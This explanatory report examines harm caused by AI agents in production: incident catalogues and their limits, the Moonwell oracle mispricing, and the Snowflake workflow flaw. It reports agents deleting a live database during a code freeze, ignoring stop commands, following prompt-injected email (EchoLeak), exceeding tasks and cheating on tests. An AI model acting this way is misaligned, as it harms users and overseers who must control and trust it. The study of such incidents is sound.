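# Harm done by AI agents in production: faulty code approvals, mishandled complaints and wrong regulated records

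## What counts as an AI agent causing harm in production?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use and acts on the results. A language model on its own only writes text, but it can also change things when it is connected to tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a customer database. Companies and public bodies now use agents to review and alter software, answer customers and fill in records that the law requires to be correct. Some of that work has done harm. Journalists, vendors and researchers use "agent", "incident" and "harm" to mean different things, so these words need fixed meanings before anyone can say how much harm was done or whose fault it was.

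### Agents and the places they work

An AI agent at a travel firm might read a customer's email asking for a later flight, look up the booking, change the date and send the new ticket. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer for the research lab of the French data protection authority, describes the steps in such a task. The model receives a request and breaks it into a plan. It then calls a tool by writing a request to another program in the format that the program's documentation prescribes. It reads the result, picks the next step, and repeats this process until it reports that it has finished. Some steps may wait for the user's approval.

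The definition above comes almost word for word from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt reported agent incidents offline at Texas A&M University to test what had caused them. By February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had found around ten competing definitions. In most of them, an agent takes in information from its surroundings and affects them. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also requires a goal and a degree of autonomy. In that paper, "agentic AI" means several agents working together. EU law does not define AI agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, and the AI Act covers them only because they fit its broader definitions of AI systems and models.

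Darous, following the French computing institute Inria, uses the term "agent" for programs that act, such as by moving money, and not for programs that only fetch information, such as by looking up a bank balance and displaying it.

Production means the live systems that customers, staff or citizens depend on. A web shop that takes orders is in production, unlike the copy on which its programmers test a new checkout page. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the builders of 86 working systems. It included pilots, which seems right, since customers in a pilot can also lose money. Its interviews covered agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, help sales staff with customer care and help engineers sort through technical faults. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The data came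 largely from events and the researchers' own contacts, so they lean towards teams whose agents worked. They also date from April to November 2025, and the field has changed since.

An agent in production usually has a developer and a deployer. The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on its own systems or with its own customers. When a dental practice rents a booking agent from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the practice is the deployer.

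### Code changes, complaints and records

A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code, which a person or a program reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. For example, a programmer might change twenty lines so that a supermarket's app shows prices per kilo. Under the process described in GitHub's *About pull requests*, she works on a separate branch of the code, opens a pull request, answers colleagues' comments on particular lines while automated tests run, and merges the change once the required reviews and checks are complete.

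Code review is the check of a pull request before the merge. A colleague reads the twenty lines and notices that eggs, which the shop sells by the piece, now cost nothing. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes protection rules that let a project disable the merge button until at least one other collaborator approves the change. An AI reviewer can unblock a merge if the company lets its approval satisfy such a rule, but its review is only advice if the approval doesn't count or no rule exists. Any argument about who caused a faulty merge has to start with how the project set these rules.

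Escalation means passing a customer's case from an automated system to a person with authority to resolve it. For example, when a customer types that her parcel has arrived broken for the second time, the chat program hands the conversation to an employee who can order a refund. The employee needs that authority because someone who can only repeat the same policy cannot resolve her case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 documented incidents, treats a failed escalation as a separate failure from the mistake that made the customer ask for a human.

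A regulated record is one whose content or classification must follow rules set by law or a regulator. Examples include drug production records and medical records, such as the chart where a nurse notes a dose. Errors in these records can go unnoticed for a long time, because the next reader usually cannot see what happened and takes the entry as fact.

### Harm that happened and harm that somebody showed was possible

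In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of its customer SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on the message. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the model will read it and the model follows it as if its user had written it.

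*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports, classifies the SaaStr incident and EchoLeak differently, though many lists of AI incidents would include both. Realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, as SaaStr did. EchoLeak is a demonstrated failure, because nobody has documented a customer who lost data to it. The paper that described the attack has both "real-world" and "production" in its title, and the product was live, but the attack was a proof of concept.

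Whether an event caused realised harm is also separate from how it came to light. An attacker can target a real company and fail, causing no realised harm. Researchers can also hurt bystanders, as in one experiment in the registry that ended with attacker-controlled code running on the machines of 16 people who had never agreed to take part. Kumar and colleagues rightly count that as realised harm.

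The distinction matters because the two groups have different causes. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M collected, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products involved an adversary, while 62 of the 72 cases of real-world harm had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Pooling the two groups would make attackers look like the main problem. The labels call for some caution because language models assigned them from summaries of the reports, though one of the researchers checked 30 at random and agreed with all of them.

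Laboratory reruns belong with the demonstrated failures. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M rebuilt the Replit incident offline, and a newer model wiped the database again, but the rows were synthetic and nobody lost anything. A rerun is good evidence of how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that anyone else was harmed.

A loss can be real without an AI agent's decision having caused it. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. For each case, we therefore also need to ask who or what took the harmful step.

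### Who took the harmful step

Kumar and colleagues sort their records by causal role: the agent acted, a person acted on its output, or the AI system was the target. A fourth category, for cases in which someone merely drew a response out of a model, has only two records. Three invented examples show the difference between the main three.

- Code (invented): An agent at an online shop reviews a pull request that tidies up the discount rules. It overlooks that the new version accepts expired vouchers, approves the change and merges it, and the shop sells at a loss all weekend. The agent acted.
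- Customer service (invented): An agent at an electricity supplier summarises a complaint about a double charge and notes, wrongly, that the customer got her money back in March. An employee reads the summary and closes the complaint. A person acted on the agent's output.
- Records (invented): A drug maker's agent files the temperature log for each batch. An intruder breaks into the agent's software, copies the password stored there and uses it to alter three entries. The agent was the target of an attack, and its own filing was correct.

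A small change in the facts can move a case from one role to another. If the shop's agent had only commented that the change looked fine and an engineer had merged it, a person would have acted on the agent's output. If the intruder had hidden a sentence in a supplier's delivery note telling the agent to lower the temperatures, and the agent had complied, the agent would have acted because it altered the record, even though an attacker prompted it. The registry similarly counts a system's automatic fetching of data as the agent's action if no human choice came before the consequential request.

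Real reports often give too little detail to settle the point. Kumar and colleagues flag the AI's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. They also work for a company that sells agent-security products, which could bias their choice of incidents more than their definitions.

An agent's role in causing harm depends heavily on how the deployer set it up. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much work it does between human checks. When a person sees each piece of output, harm more often requires that person to act on it, whereas an agent that runs longer alone can make a mistake that affects the outside world before anyone looks. Pan and colleagues' survey suggests that human supervision was still common in 2025, and that people were the last check even on many agents used by outside customers.

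An AI agent can still count as causing harm when a person acted on its output. The Carnegie Mellon team cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. The employee at the electricity supplier may have sixty summaries to get through before lunch. We can know that a person acted on the output without knowing how much real choice they had.

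### Why older chatbots and classifiers are in the evidence

A strict definition of "agent" would exclude a lot of useful material. The first public version of ChatGPT, in November 2022, was a language model with no outside tools. Darous dates its web browsing to March 2023 and its link to a much broader range of outside applications to June 2025. When a chatbot that can only talk gives a customer a false answer about a refund, only the customer acts, by buying the ticket or giving up the claim. In everyday usage, "conversational agent" covers both the simplest chatbot and a system that can cancel an order. Classifiers are even further from being agents. They sort each case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", and leave the next step to a person or another program.

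These systems are worth including partly for comparison. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon treat agency as a matter of degree and use less autonomous systems as a baseline, because researchers who observe a failure only in a highly autonomous agent cannot tell whether the autonomy made a difference. They identified twelve kinds of failure and found all of them at both ends of the scale. Some older automation also took many actions without a modern language model. In a case that the AI Incident Database dates to 2018, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians out to faults by mistake, even while staff tried to stop it.

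The other reason to include older systems is that documented cases involving true agents are plentiful for code, but fewer for customer service and fewest for regulated records. The older systems did some of the same jobs for the same public. Kumar and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, so evidence about those has to come from elsewhere. This report labels each such case "chatbot" or "classifier" where it comes up. These cases can show how an organisation mishandled an automated mistake, but they are weak evidence of what a tool-using agent would do in the same role.

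### Noticing, stopping and telling

Detection lag is the time from the first wrong action until someone responsible notices it. A customer's report of the error does not count as detection if it goes to a chatbot that passes nothing on. The time to contain the harm starts when someone responsible notices and ends when the harm stops growing. The time to disclose it starts at the same moment and ends when the people affected, or the public, hear about it.

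Detecting an error quickly does not guarantee a small loss. A director at Meta watched OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, start deleting her inbox. Her stop commands had no effect, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and killed the program. Deloitte's errors in Australia took longer to detect. It delivered a A$440,000 report to a government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, produced by a chain of AI tools. Nothing in the report indicated that these were false, and an academic outside the firm found them only after publication.

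Disclosure can come after both. Kumar and colleagues order their registry by the date each event became public, so the year listed for an incident may be later than the year the harm began.

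## How many incidents are on record, and how reliable are the records?

Nobody has a full count of the harm that AI agents have done in production. Several groups of researchers have built catalogues from public reports, and their totals range from 44 to 695, mostly because each group counted something different. Adding the totals would count some events more than once, since the catalogues overlap. The SaaStr deletion, for example, appears in at least three of them.

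### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, legal records, vendors' disclosures and the press. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement and are excluded from the counts. The quotation shows that somebody made the claim, but not that the claim is true. One curator assigned the labels and a second person checked all of them with the curator's answers visible, so it is unknown how often two people working separately would have agreed.

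In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself acted. Of those 336, 81 involved realised harm, which is 24%. A hurried reader could take this to mean that agents do harm a quarter of the time. But a failure rate divides failures by attempts, and the registry has no figure for attempts. Nobody files a report when an agent changes a flight booking correctly. The 24% compares published reports of harm with published reports of all kinds, so it depends on who publishes. The registry's own breakdown of the 336 records makes this plain:

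| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed to or by a vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 78 | 1 |

In the top two rows, 78 of 94 records (83%) involved realised harm, compared with 3 of 242 in the bottom two. If security researchers had reported nothing for a year, the overall share would have been higher even if no agent had behaved worse. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%.

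The mix of reports can also create misleading patterns. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 records on assistants are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of reports, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. These data therefore can't establish that autonomy matters, though it may well.

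### What happened when researchers checked the reports

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M compiled a catalogue of incidents, ROGUE-AI, to establish what had happened in them before rebuilding any. Language-model agents searched the web in six rounds and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's or the victim's own account of the failure.

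Of the 253 records, 168 were confirmed as written and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed. So reported agent incidents rarely turn out to be false, but their details are wrong fairly often. Some of the errors may have come from the agents that collected the reports, not from the press.

The researchers then kept only the 199 incidents in which the agent had chosen the harmful action and which they could rerun without training a model. In 72 of them, somebody suffered harm in real-world use, most often loss of data (32 cases). The others are 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 incidents from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns that appeared in threat reports.

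Of those 72 cases, 62 had no attacker, and that count looks fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues had another model label the incidents again without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed in 66 cases on whether there had been an attacker. Errors on that scale could change the count by a few incidents, but accidents would still far outnumber attacks.

### Broader and narrower collections

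Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon started with 3,754 records from two general databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, and they kept 695 after reading the sources.

The corpus is the largest of the catalogues partly because it defines agents so broadly. The researchers put 453 of the incidents in their low-autonomy group, which includes many chatbots and voice assistants. In one entry, an Alexa speaker in Germany played music at full volume at two in the morning until the neighbours called the police. The 242 high-autonomy incidents involve systems closer to agents in the strict sense, although they include a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot.

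Unusually, the Carnegie Mellon team also estimated how many incidents their search had missed. They drew 280 records at random from the 2,775 it had passed over, and 23 of them qualified for the corpus. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 qualifying incidents in the two databases, roughly a quarter of the total.

The databases are also incomplete. Among entries with "agent" in the title, the researchers found 20 incidents in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. The total number of incidents can't be reliably estimated from this overlap because the databases aren't independent samples. Both draw on media reports, so an incident that no journalist heard about is likely to be missing from both.

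*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has a much narrower subject. It collects 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so an agent that simply overlooked an expired voucher would not qualify. METR scored how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it hid, but not how much damage it did. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions that amounted to cheating and picked the most interesting.

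Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Of the 24, Anthropic published 21 in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models, and OpenAI published the other three in a blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes about its models' misconduct, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M give a similar warning about their own counts by vendor, in which Anthropic and OpenAI lead with 53 and 50 incidents.

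### Disagreement about causes

Counting incidents is easier than agreeing on why they happened. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assembled 62 agent failures to test a theory that agents need control at four levels: the single agent, the interaction between agents, human supervision, and the technical operation of all the agents a company runs. They had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the relevant facts from 363 candidate reports and applied fixed rules to decide which level had failed. They then repeated the exercise with a GPT-5.6 model and the same instructions.

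Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders, was 0.643 here, which is moderate to good. A kappa of 1 means the coders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report concerned an agent at all. Settling them increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62, so nearly a fifth of the final collection depended on how they were settled.

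The coders agreed far less on the contributing causes, meaning the levels that failed besides the main one. The average overlap between their lists was 0.173. For comparison, two coders who each name two causes and share one have an overlap of 0.33. Yet the headline finding, that 82% of the failures involved more than one level, depends on these contributing causes. The first author resolved the disagreements and recorded his reasons, so others can inspect his decisions, but they are not independent. For now, the 82% is best treated as one team's reading of the reports.

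Other teams got more consistent results. Two people at Carnegie Mellon separately coded 139 incidents for the kind of failure, with kappa ranging from 0.74 to 0.93. At Texas A&M, a model labelled the 72 harmful incidents twice and chose the same root cause both times in 55 of them. Both teams' coders worked from written definitions of each category, and coders also find it easier to pick the main cause than to list everything that contributed. But even good agreement shows only that the coders read the reports in the same way, and they will all miss anything the company's account of a failure leaves out.

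### Are incidents becoming more common?

ROGUE-AI includes 63 eligible incidents from all of 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Nearly all of the growth is in incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Telukunta and colleagues found 37 incidents from 2025 and only 11 from the first seven months of 2026. Both teams searched public reports of agent failures. Their opposite trends probably have more to do with how they searched, and how soon new events reached their sources, than with what the agents did.

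A reliable catalogue would still leave the question open. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

The monthly incident rate in ROGUE-AI rose about 2.6-fold between 2025 and 2026. If people reported the same share of failures in both years, agents became more harmful per task if they did twice as much work in 2026, but less harmful if they did three times as much. Good figures on use would help determine whether harm per task rose or fell, but Mengesha and colleagues say that for most kinds of AI harm such figures either don't exist or aren't public.

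The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching database entries for 2025. A language model estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Kumar and colleagues likewise record a malware campaign once, however many victims it had. An agent that gives the same wrong answer to fifty thousand customers could therefore count as one incident, just as it would if it had misinformed only one.

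### Why so many of the records concern code

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI, and customer-facing agents for 5. ROGUE-AI has no category for regulated records. If an agent entered a wrong dose in a patient's chart, Wang and colleagues might file the case under enterprise agents, which have 17 incidents, but a reader couldn't tell from the totals. The Agent Incident Registry sorts its records into twelve kinds of system and has no category for regulated records either, so the lack of a count doesn't show that agents have made no errors in them.

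Part of the imbalance may be real. A coding agent often has a command line and can destroy a database in one step, whereas many customer-service programs can only send text. The Texas A&M team also required the agent to have acted through a tool, which excludes a chatbot that only tells a customer something false, so their count of five would be higher under a looser definition.

But visibility must explain much of it. A harm enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent and describes it where a researcher will look. All of this is easiest with code. A missing database is hard to overlook, and the victim is often the person who was running the agent and still has the log. Programmers also have public places to report faults. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) found 547 confirmed safety failures of coding tools in GitHub's issue lists. That is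 eight times the number of coding incidents in ROGUE-AI, and customer service and medicine have no obvious equivalent to these lists.

Telukunta and colleagues expect public data to under-represent silent failures, including those in which human oversight failed without anyone noticing. For example, a customer whose complaint an agent wrongly closed sees only her own case and may not know that she dealt with an agent, and the company keeps the transcript. A patient may never read a wrong entry in his chart, and a nurse who spots the error can't post the chart online.

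The figures of 67 and 5 count reports, so the true ratio could be quite different. That doesn't prove that customer service and record-keeping have as much hidden harm as has been found in code. A better test would be to check a random sample of an organisation's transcripts or records, because that doesn't depend on anyone having complained.

### Who reports and who stays silent

Journalists prefer sudden, dramatic failures to slow ones. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that databases built from news reports contain too many acute events reported in English and too few harms that build up gradually or spread thinly over many people. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some foreign events. Only 29 of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI depend on news reports alone, which limits the effect of careless headlines but doesn't correct for events that no one wrote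 about.

A security researcher who finds a way to trick an agent gains a reputation by publishing it, and a firm that sells protection may gain customers. Neither gains much from reporting that an agent deleted the wrong folder without anyone's help. This helps explain why ROGUE-AI contains more demonstrated attacks than cases of real harm, even though attackers caused little of that harm. Safeguards that work also attract little attention. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed, and an incident that a safeguard prevented is unlikely to be recorded at all.

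Few public records come from the companies that suffer or cause the harm, although they know most about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents involving all kinds of AI with the filings in which companies must tell the US securities regulator about their material risks. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

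This kind of silence can be legal. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one customer's lost refund is not important to investors. The filings did cover the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, a group that includes errors and security weaknesses. Companies thus often tell investors that their AI might fail but hardly ever report actual failures.

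Laws that require incident reports don't fill the gaps in the public record. Mengesha and colleagues found such laws for AI only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. Under the EU rules, reports go to authorities that have no duty to publish them. The two American laws apply to a few developers and to events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. If a dental practice's booking agent lost a week of appointments, the practice would almost certainly not have to report it under any of these laws.

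### Accounts that nobody can check

Anonymous accounts from people who work with agents can add to the little that companies say publicly, but they are hard to check. Two of the 44 incidents on METR's list come from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity. METR may have good grounds for believing them, but an outsider can't ask the company what the agent had access to or whether a customer lost anything.

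Telukunta and colleagues write that the most serious near-incidents on the agent platforms they have run for large enterprises never had a single cause. They don't name any companies, give dates or say how many near-incidents there were. The account may well be accurate, but it supports the theory their paper proposes, and readers can't tell whether the team selectively remembered the cases that fitted it best.

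Posts on social media are a little better, since readers can see the post and sometimes a transcript. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents posted on X in which AI systems appeared to work covertly against their users. It acknowledges that confidentiality may prevent developers inside companies from sharing transcripts, and that the posts overrepresent dramatic behaviour and technically skilled users. Unverified accounts like these can help auditors decide what to look for, but they don't belong in a count of realised harm.

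Reports from named sources can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M found that published reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or the tool output it read just before the harmful step. Without those details, an outsider may be able to confirm that a database disappeared but have no way to find out why the agent deleted it.

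## How does faulty code get past AI and human review?

In 2026, two simple coding mistakes each passed several checks. They are better documented than most agent incidents because both went through pull requests on public code. In February, a pricing mistake at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, cost the service and its borrowers millions of dollars. In June, a change at the data company Snowflake allowed any GitHub user to run commands on a machine that held one of the company's access keys. AI tools had worked on both pull requests, and commentators first blamed the tools. Later evidence suggested that an engineer made the Snowflake mistake, and nobody has established who wrote the faulty line at Moonwell.

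### A price with one factor missing

Moonwell runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold the deposits and apply the lending rules automatically. A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral becomes worth too little to cover the loan, anyone may repay some of the debt and, as an incentive, take some of the collateral at a small discount. This is called liquidation, and bots do most of it. The contracts get their prices from oracles, which are programs that supply outside data to a blockchain.

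One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues to customers who lock up ether to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH is worth more than one ether: about 1.12 ether in February 2026. Finding its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

price of cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether ≈ 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200

Moonwell's new code left out the second factor. The oracle returned 1.12, and the lending contracts treated it as a price of $1.12.

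A routine upgrade introduced the mistake. When an oracle reports a new price, the first bot to act on it can make a profit, and Moonwell wanted to keep some of that profit by routing its prices through an extra layer of contracts. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, gives the fullest account of the approval. A core contributor submitted the change as pull request 578. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and it was merged. Putting it into effect also required a vote by holders of Moonwell's governance token, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour.

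The upgrade took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. Bots started liquidating in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. A bot could now repay about one dollar of somebody's debt and take a token worth $2,200, and the bots took 1,096 of them. A smaller group of users instead deposited a little collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it.

Anthias Labs, the firm that manages Moonwell's risks, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This ended the cheap loans but not the liquidations, which could only be stopped by correcting the price. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days and "could not be bypassed". Such a delay gives users time to withdraw their money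 before a change they dislike. In this case, the delay had not given anyone a reason to object to the faulty upgrade, and it then kept the wrong price in place.

### Who lost what

After the liquidations, Moonwell had $1,779,045 of bad debt, or loans no longer covered by collateral. According to Rekt's breakdown, borrowers owed $1.03 million of this (58%) in cbETH and most of the rest in ether and a dollar-backed token. This suggests that users who borrowed cbETH cheaply caused much of the bad debt, and that the liquidations may have caused less than half of it.

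Borrowers also lost money. Moonwell's team identified about 181 borrowers with net losses totaling $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article that its publisher says AI helped to produce. The team calculated each loss by valuing the seized cbETH at $2,200 a token and subtracting the debt that the liquidators had repaid.

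Adding borrowers' losses under the team's formula to Moonwell's bad debt would count some losses twice. For example, an invented borrower deposits one cbETH worth $2,200 and borrows $1,000. A bot repays $1 of her loan and takes the cbETH. By the formula, she has lost $2,199, but she still has the $1,000 she borrowed, and her account shows a $999 debt with no collateral. If she never repays it, she is $1,200 worse off and Moonwell is $999 worse off, a total of $2,199, so the formula's figure already includes Moonwell's loss.

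At $2,200 each, the 1,096 seized tokens in the first reports are worth $2.41 million, which is less than the borrowers' net losses. The team must therefore have counted more seized tokens, probably because its review covered liquidations until 18 February.

The team proposed to pay the borrowers $310,000 at once and, if the token holders agreed, the remaining $2.37 million from Moonwell's revenue over the next twelve months. Any money that borrowers had not claimed by the end of the year would expire. Even borrowers who were repaid in full could wait up to a year for most of their money, and the later payments depended on people continuing to use Moonwell after it had mispriced its customers' savings.

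### Did Claude write the faulty line?

The commit message, the note that programmers attach to a set of changes, contained the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, and Opus 4.6 was its newest and strongest version at the time. The security auditor Pashov found the line and, as ForkLog reported, linked the loss to "vibe coding", or letting a model write software with little human scrutiny. This account spread quickly and reached a public incident monitor. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a summary written by a language model, names Claude as the co-author of "faulty code for a price oracle".

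A co-author line naming an AI tool is weak evidence that the tool wrote the faulty code. Coding tools often add the line automatically when they contribute to a commit, and it applies to the whole commit without identifying which lines the tool wrote. If a programmer types a wrong formula by hand and then has Claude tidy the error messages, the commit could have the same co-author line as one written entirely by Claude.

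Rekt lists what Claude contributed to this pull request:

- It corrected how the code validated a type of number that can be negative.
- It added error handling so that two configurations sharing an oracle would not cause the program to deploy it twice.
- It removed an unused import, a reference to other code that the file no longer needed.
- It changed a test so that a negative price would make the test fail.

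None of these is the price formula. Yet the same article later states that "The AI made the error", citing only the credit line as evidence. The passages of Moonwell's post-mortem that Protos quotes explain how the oracle miscalculated the price, but they don't name the formula's author. Claude may still have written the formula in an earlier step that left no trace, the contributor may have written it, or either may have copied it from an existing configuration. The public evidence shows only that Claude worked on the pull request and failed to point out the fault.

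In the last item on the list, Claude was improving a test that checked whether prices were greater than zero. Both $1.12 and $2,200 meet that condition. The improved test was correct and made the code safer against one kind of fault, but it did not guard against the fault that would soon cost $1.78 million.

Pashov later softened his criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he conceded that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but he criticised the project for testing too little. He also wrote that a human reviews an AI's code and decides what to do with it. He advised other projects to commission rigorous audits before deployment, which is reasonable advice even though he sells such audits.

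Even if Claude wrote the line, people chose to act on its output, because Claude could not merge the pull request or carry the vote itself. The incident did cause harm, so it belongs among the realised harms, with the model's role marked as debatable.

### What a test would have caught

Mikko Ohtamaa, who works for the trading software firm Trading Strategy, was sceptical of the claim that Claude had written vulnerable code. He gave Claude the pull request and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the ether rate wrong. Whatever Claude answered, this experiment tells us little about code review, because Ohtamaa had told Claude that there was a fault, that it was in an oracle address and that it affected the rate, none of which anybody knew on the day of the review.

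His main argument, about tests, holds up better. Moonwell had automated tests, but none of them checked whether a price was plausible. Such a test would deploy the new oracle on a copy of the blockchain, read each token's price and compare it with the price on an exchange. A test that rejected differences of more than 5% would have stopped a price that was 99.9% too low. Claude can write such tests, as Protos notes, but nobody seems to have asked it to.

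Moonwell also had recent reasons to want one. Two other pricing failures had left it with bad debt in the previous autumn, and no source attributes either to AI:

| Date | What went wrong with the price | Bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | During a market crash, the oracles' prices differed from those on the exchanges | $1.7 million |
| 4 November 2025 | An oracle valued one wrsETH, another token based on ether, at about 1.65 million ether | $3.7 million |
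| 15 February 2026 | The cbETH oracle left out the dollar price of ether | $1.78 million |

The three debts total about $7.2 million, though Rekt gives the total as both $7.8 million and $7 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that in November an attacker began borrowing against the inflated token within 30 seconds. Leaving out the price of ether makes a token look too cheap, but wrsETH looked far too expensive, which conflicts with Rekt's account of the November and February failures as the same missing multiplication.

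The difference affects which safeguard would have worked. A test before deployment would probably have caught the February fault, because the price was wrong from the first second. It would have missed the November fault if the oracle still returned sensible prices on the day of the test. Protos traces the November failure to a hack of another service, Balancer, which had disrupted the market for the token. Moonwell needed a limit in the live system to contain that failure, such as a rule that suspends borrowing when a price moves by more than half in a minute. Such a limit would also have helped in February. The October failure is harder to guard against, because large price movements are genuine in a real crash, and a service that suspends liquidations then may end up with more bad debt.

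Moonwell had lost money through wrong prices twice in four months and still approved a change to its pricing without a plausibility check. AI didn't cause that omission, but it may have made it easier to overlook, since a pull request with AI corrections and AI review comments looks well checked. Protos reports that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the preceding week. If those were all real code changes, no colleague could have read them all carefully, although automated commits can inflate such counts.

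### How Snowflake lost a safeguard

Snowflake's public code includes a connector, software that lets other programs use Snowflake's databases. Whenever somebody opened an issue (a public fault report on GitHub) for the connector, an automated job copied the issue's title into Jira, which Snowflake's staff use to track their work. The job needed a key to Jira to do this.

Such a job is dangerous because a stranger writes the title. The old code put the title into a separate variable and passed it to a tool that treats its input as plain text. On 18 June 2026, a pull request called "Update jira workflows" replaced this with code that pasted the title directly into the command the machine was about to run. A stranger could then write a title that ended the intended command and started another. The new code included a step to neutralise risky characters, but it ran too late, after GitHub had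 already pasted in the title.

The job also had a condition that was supposed to stop one particular bot from starting it. But the condition compared the bot's name with a field that is always empty when somebody opens an issue, so it let everyone through. A reviewer who assumed the condition worked would have thought the job much safer than it was.

Wiz, a security company that belongs to Google, found the flaw five days later with Red Agent, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. The agent obtained the key and could then read Snowflake's internal records on engineering, compliance and reported security flaws. Wiz was working within Snowflake's programme for outside security researchers. Snowflake repaired the job and replaced the key on the day of the report, and found no sign in its logs that anyone except Wiz had used the flaw. The case is a demonstrated failure in a live system,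 with no known harm to customers.

### Wiz blames the wrong author

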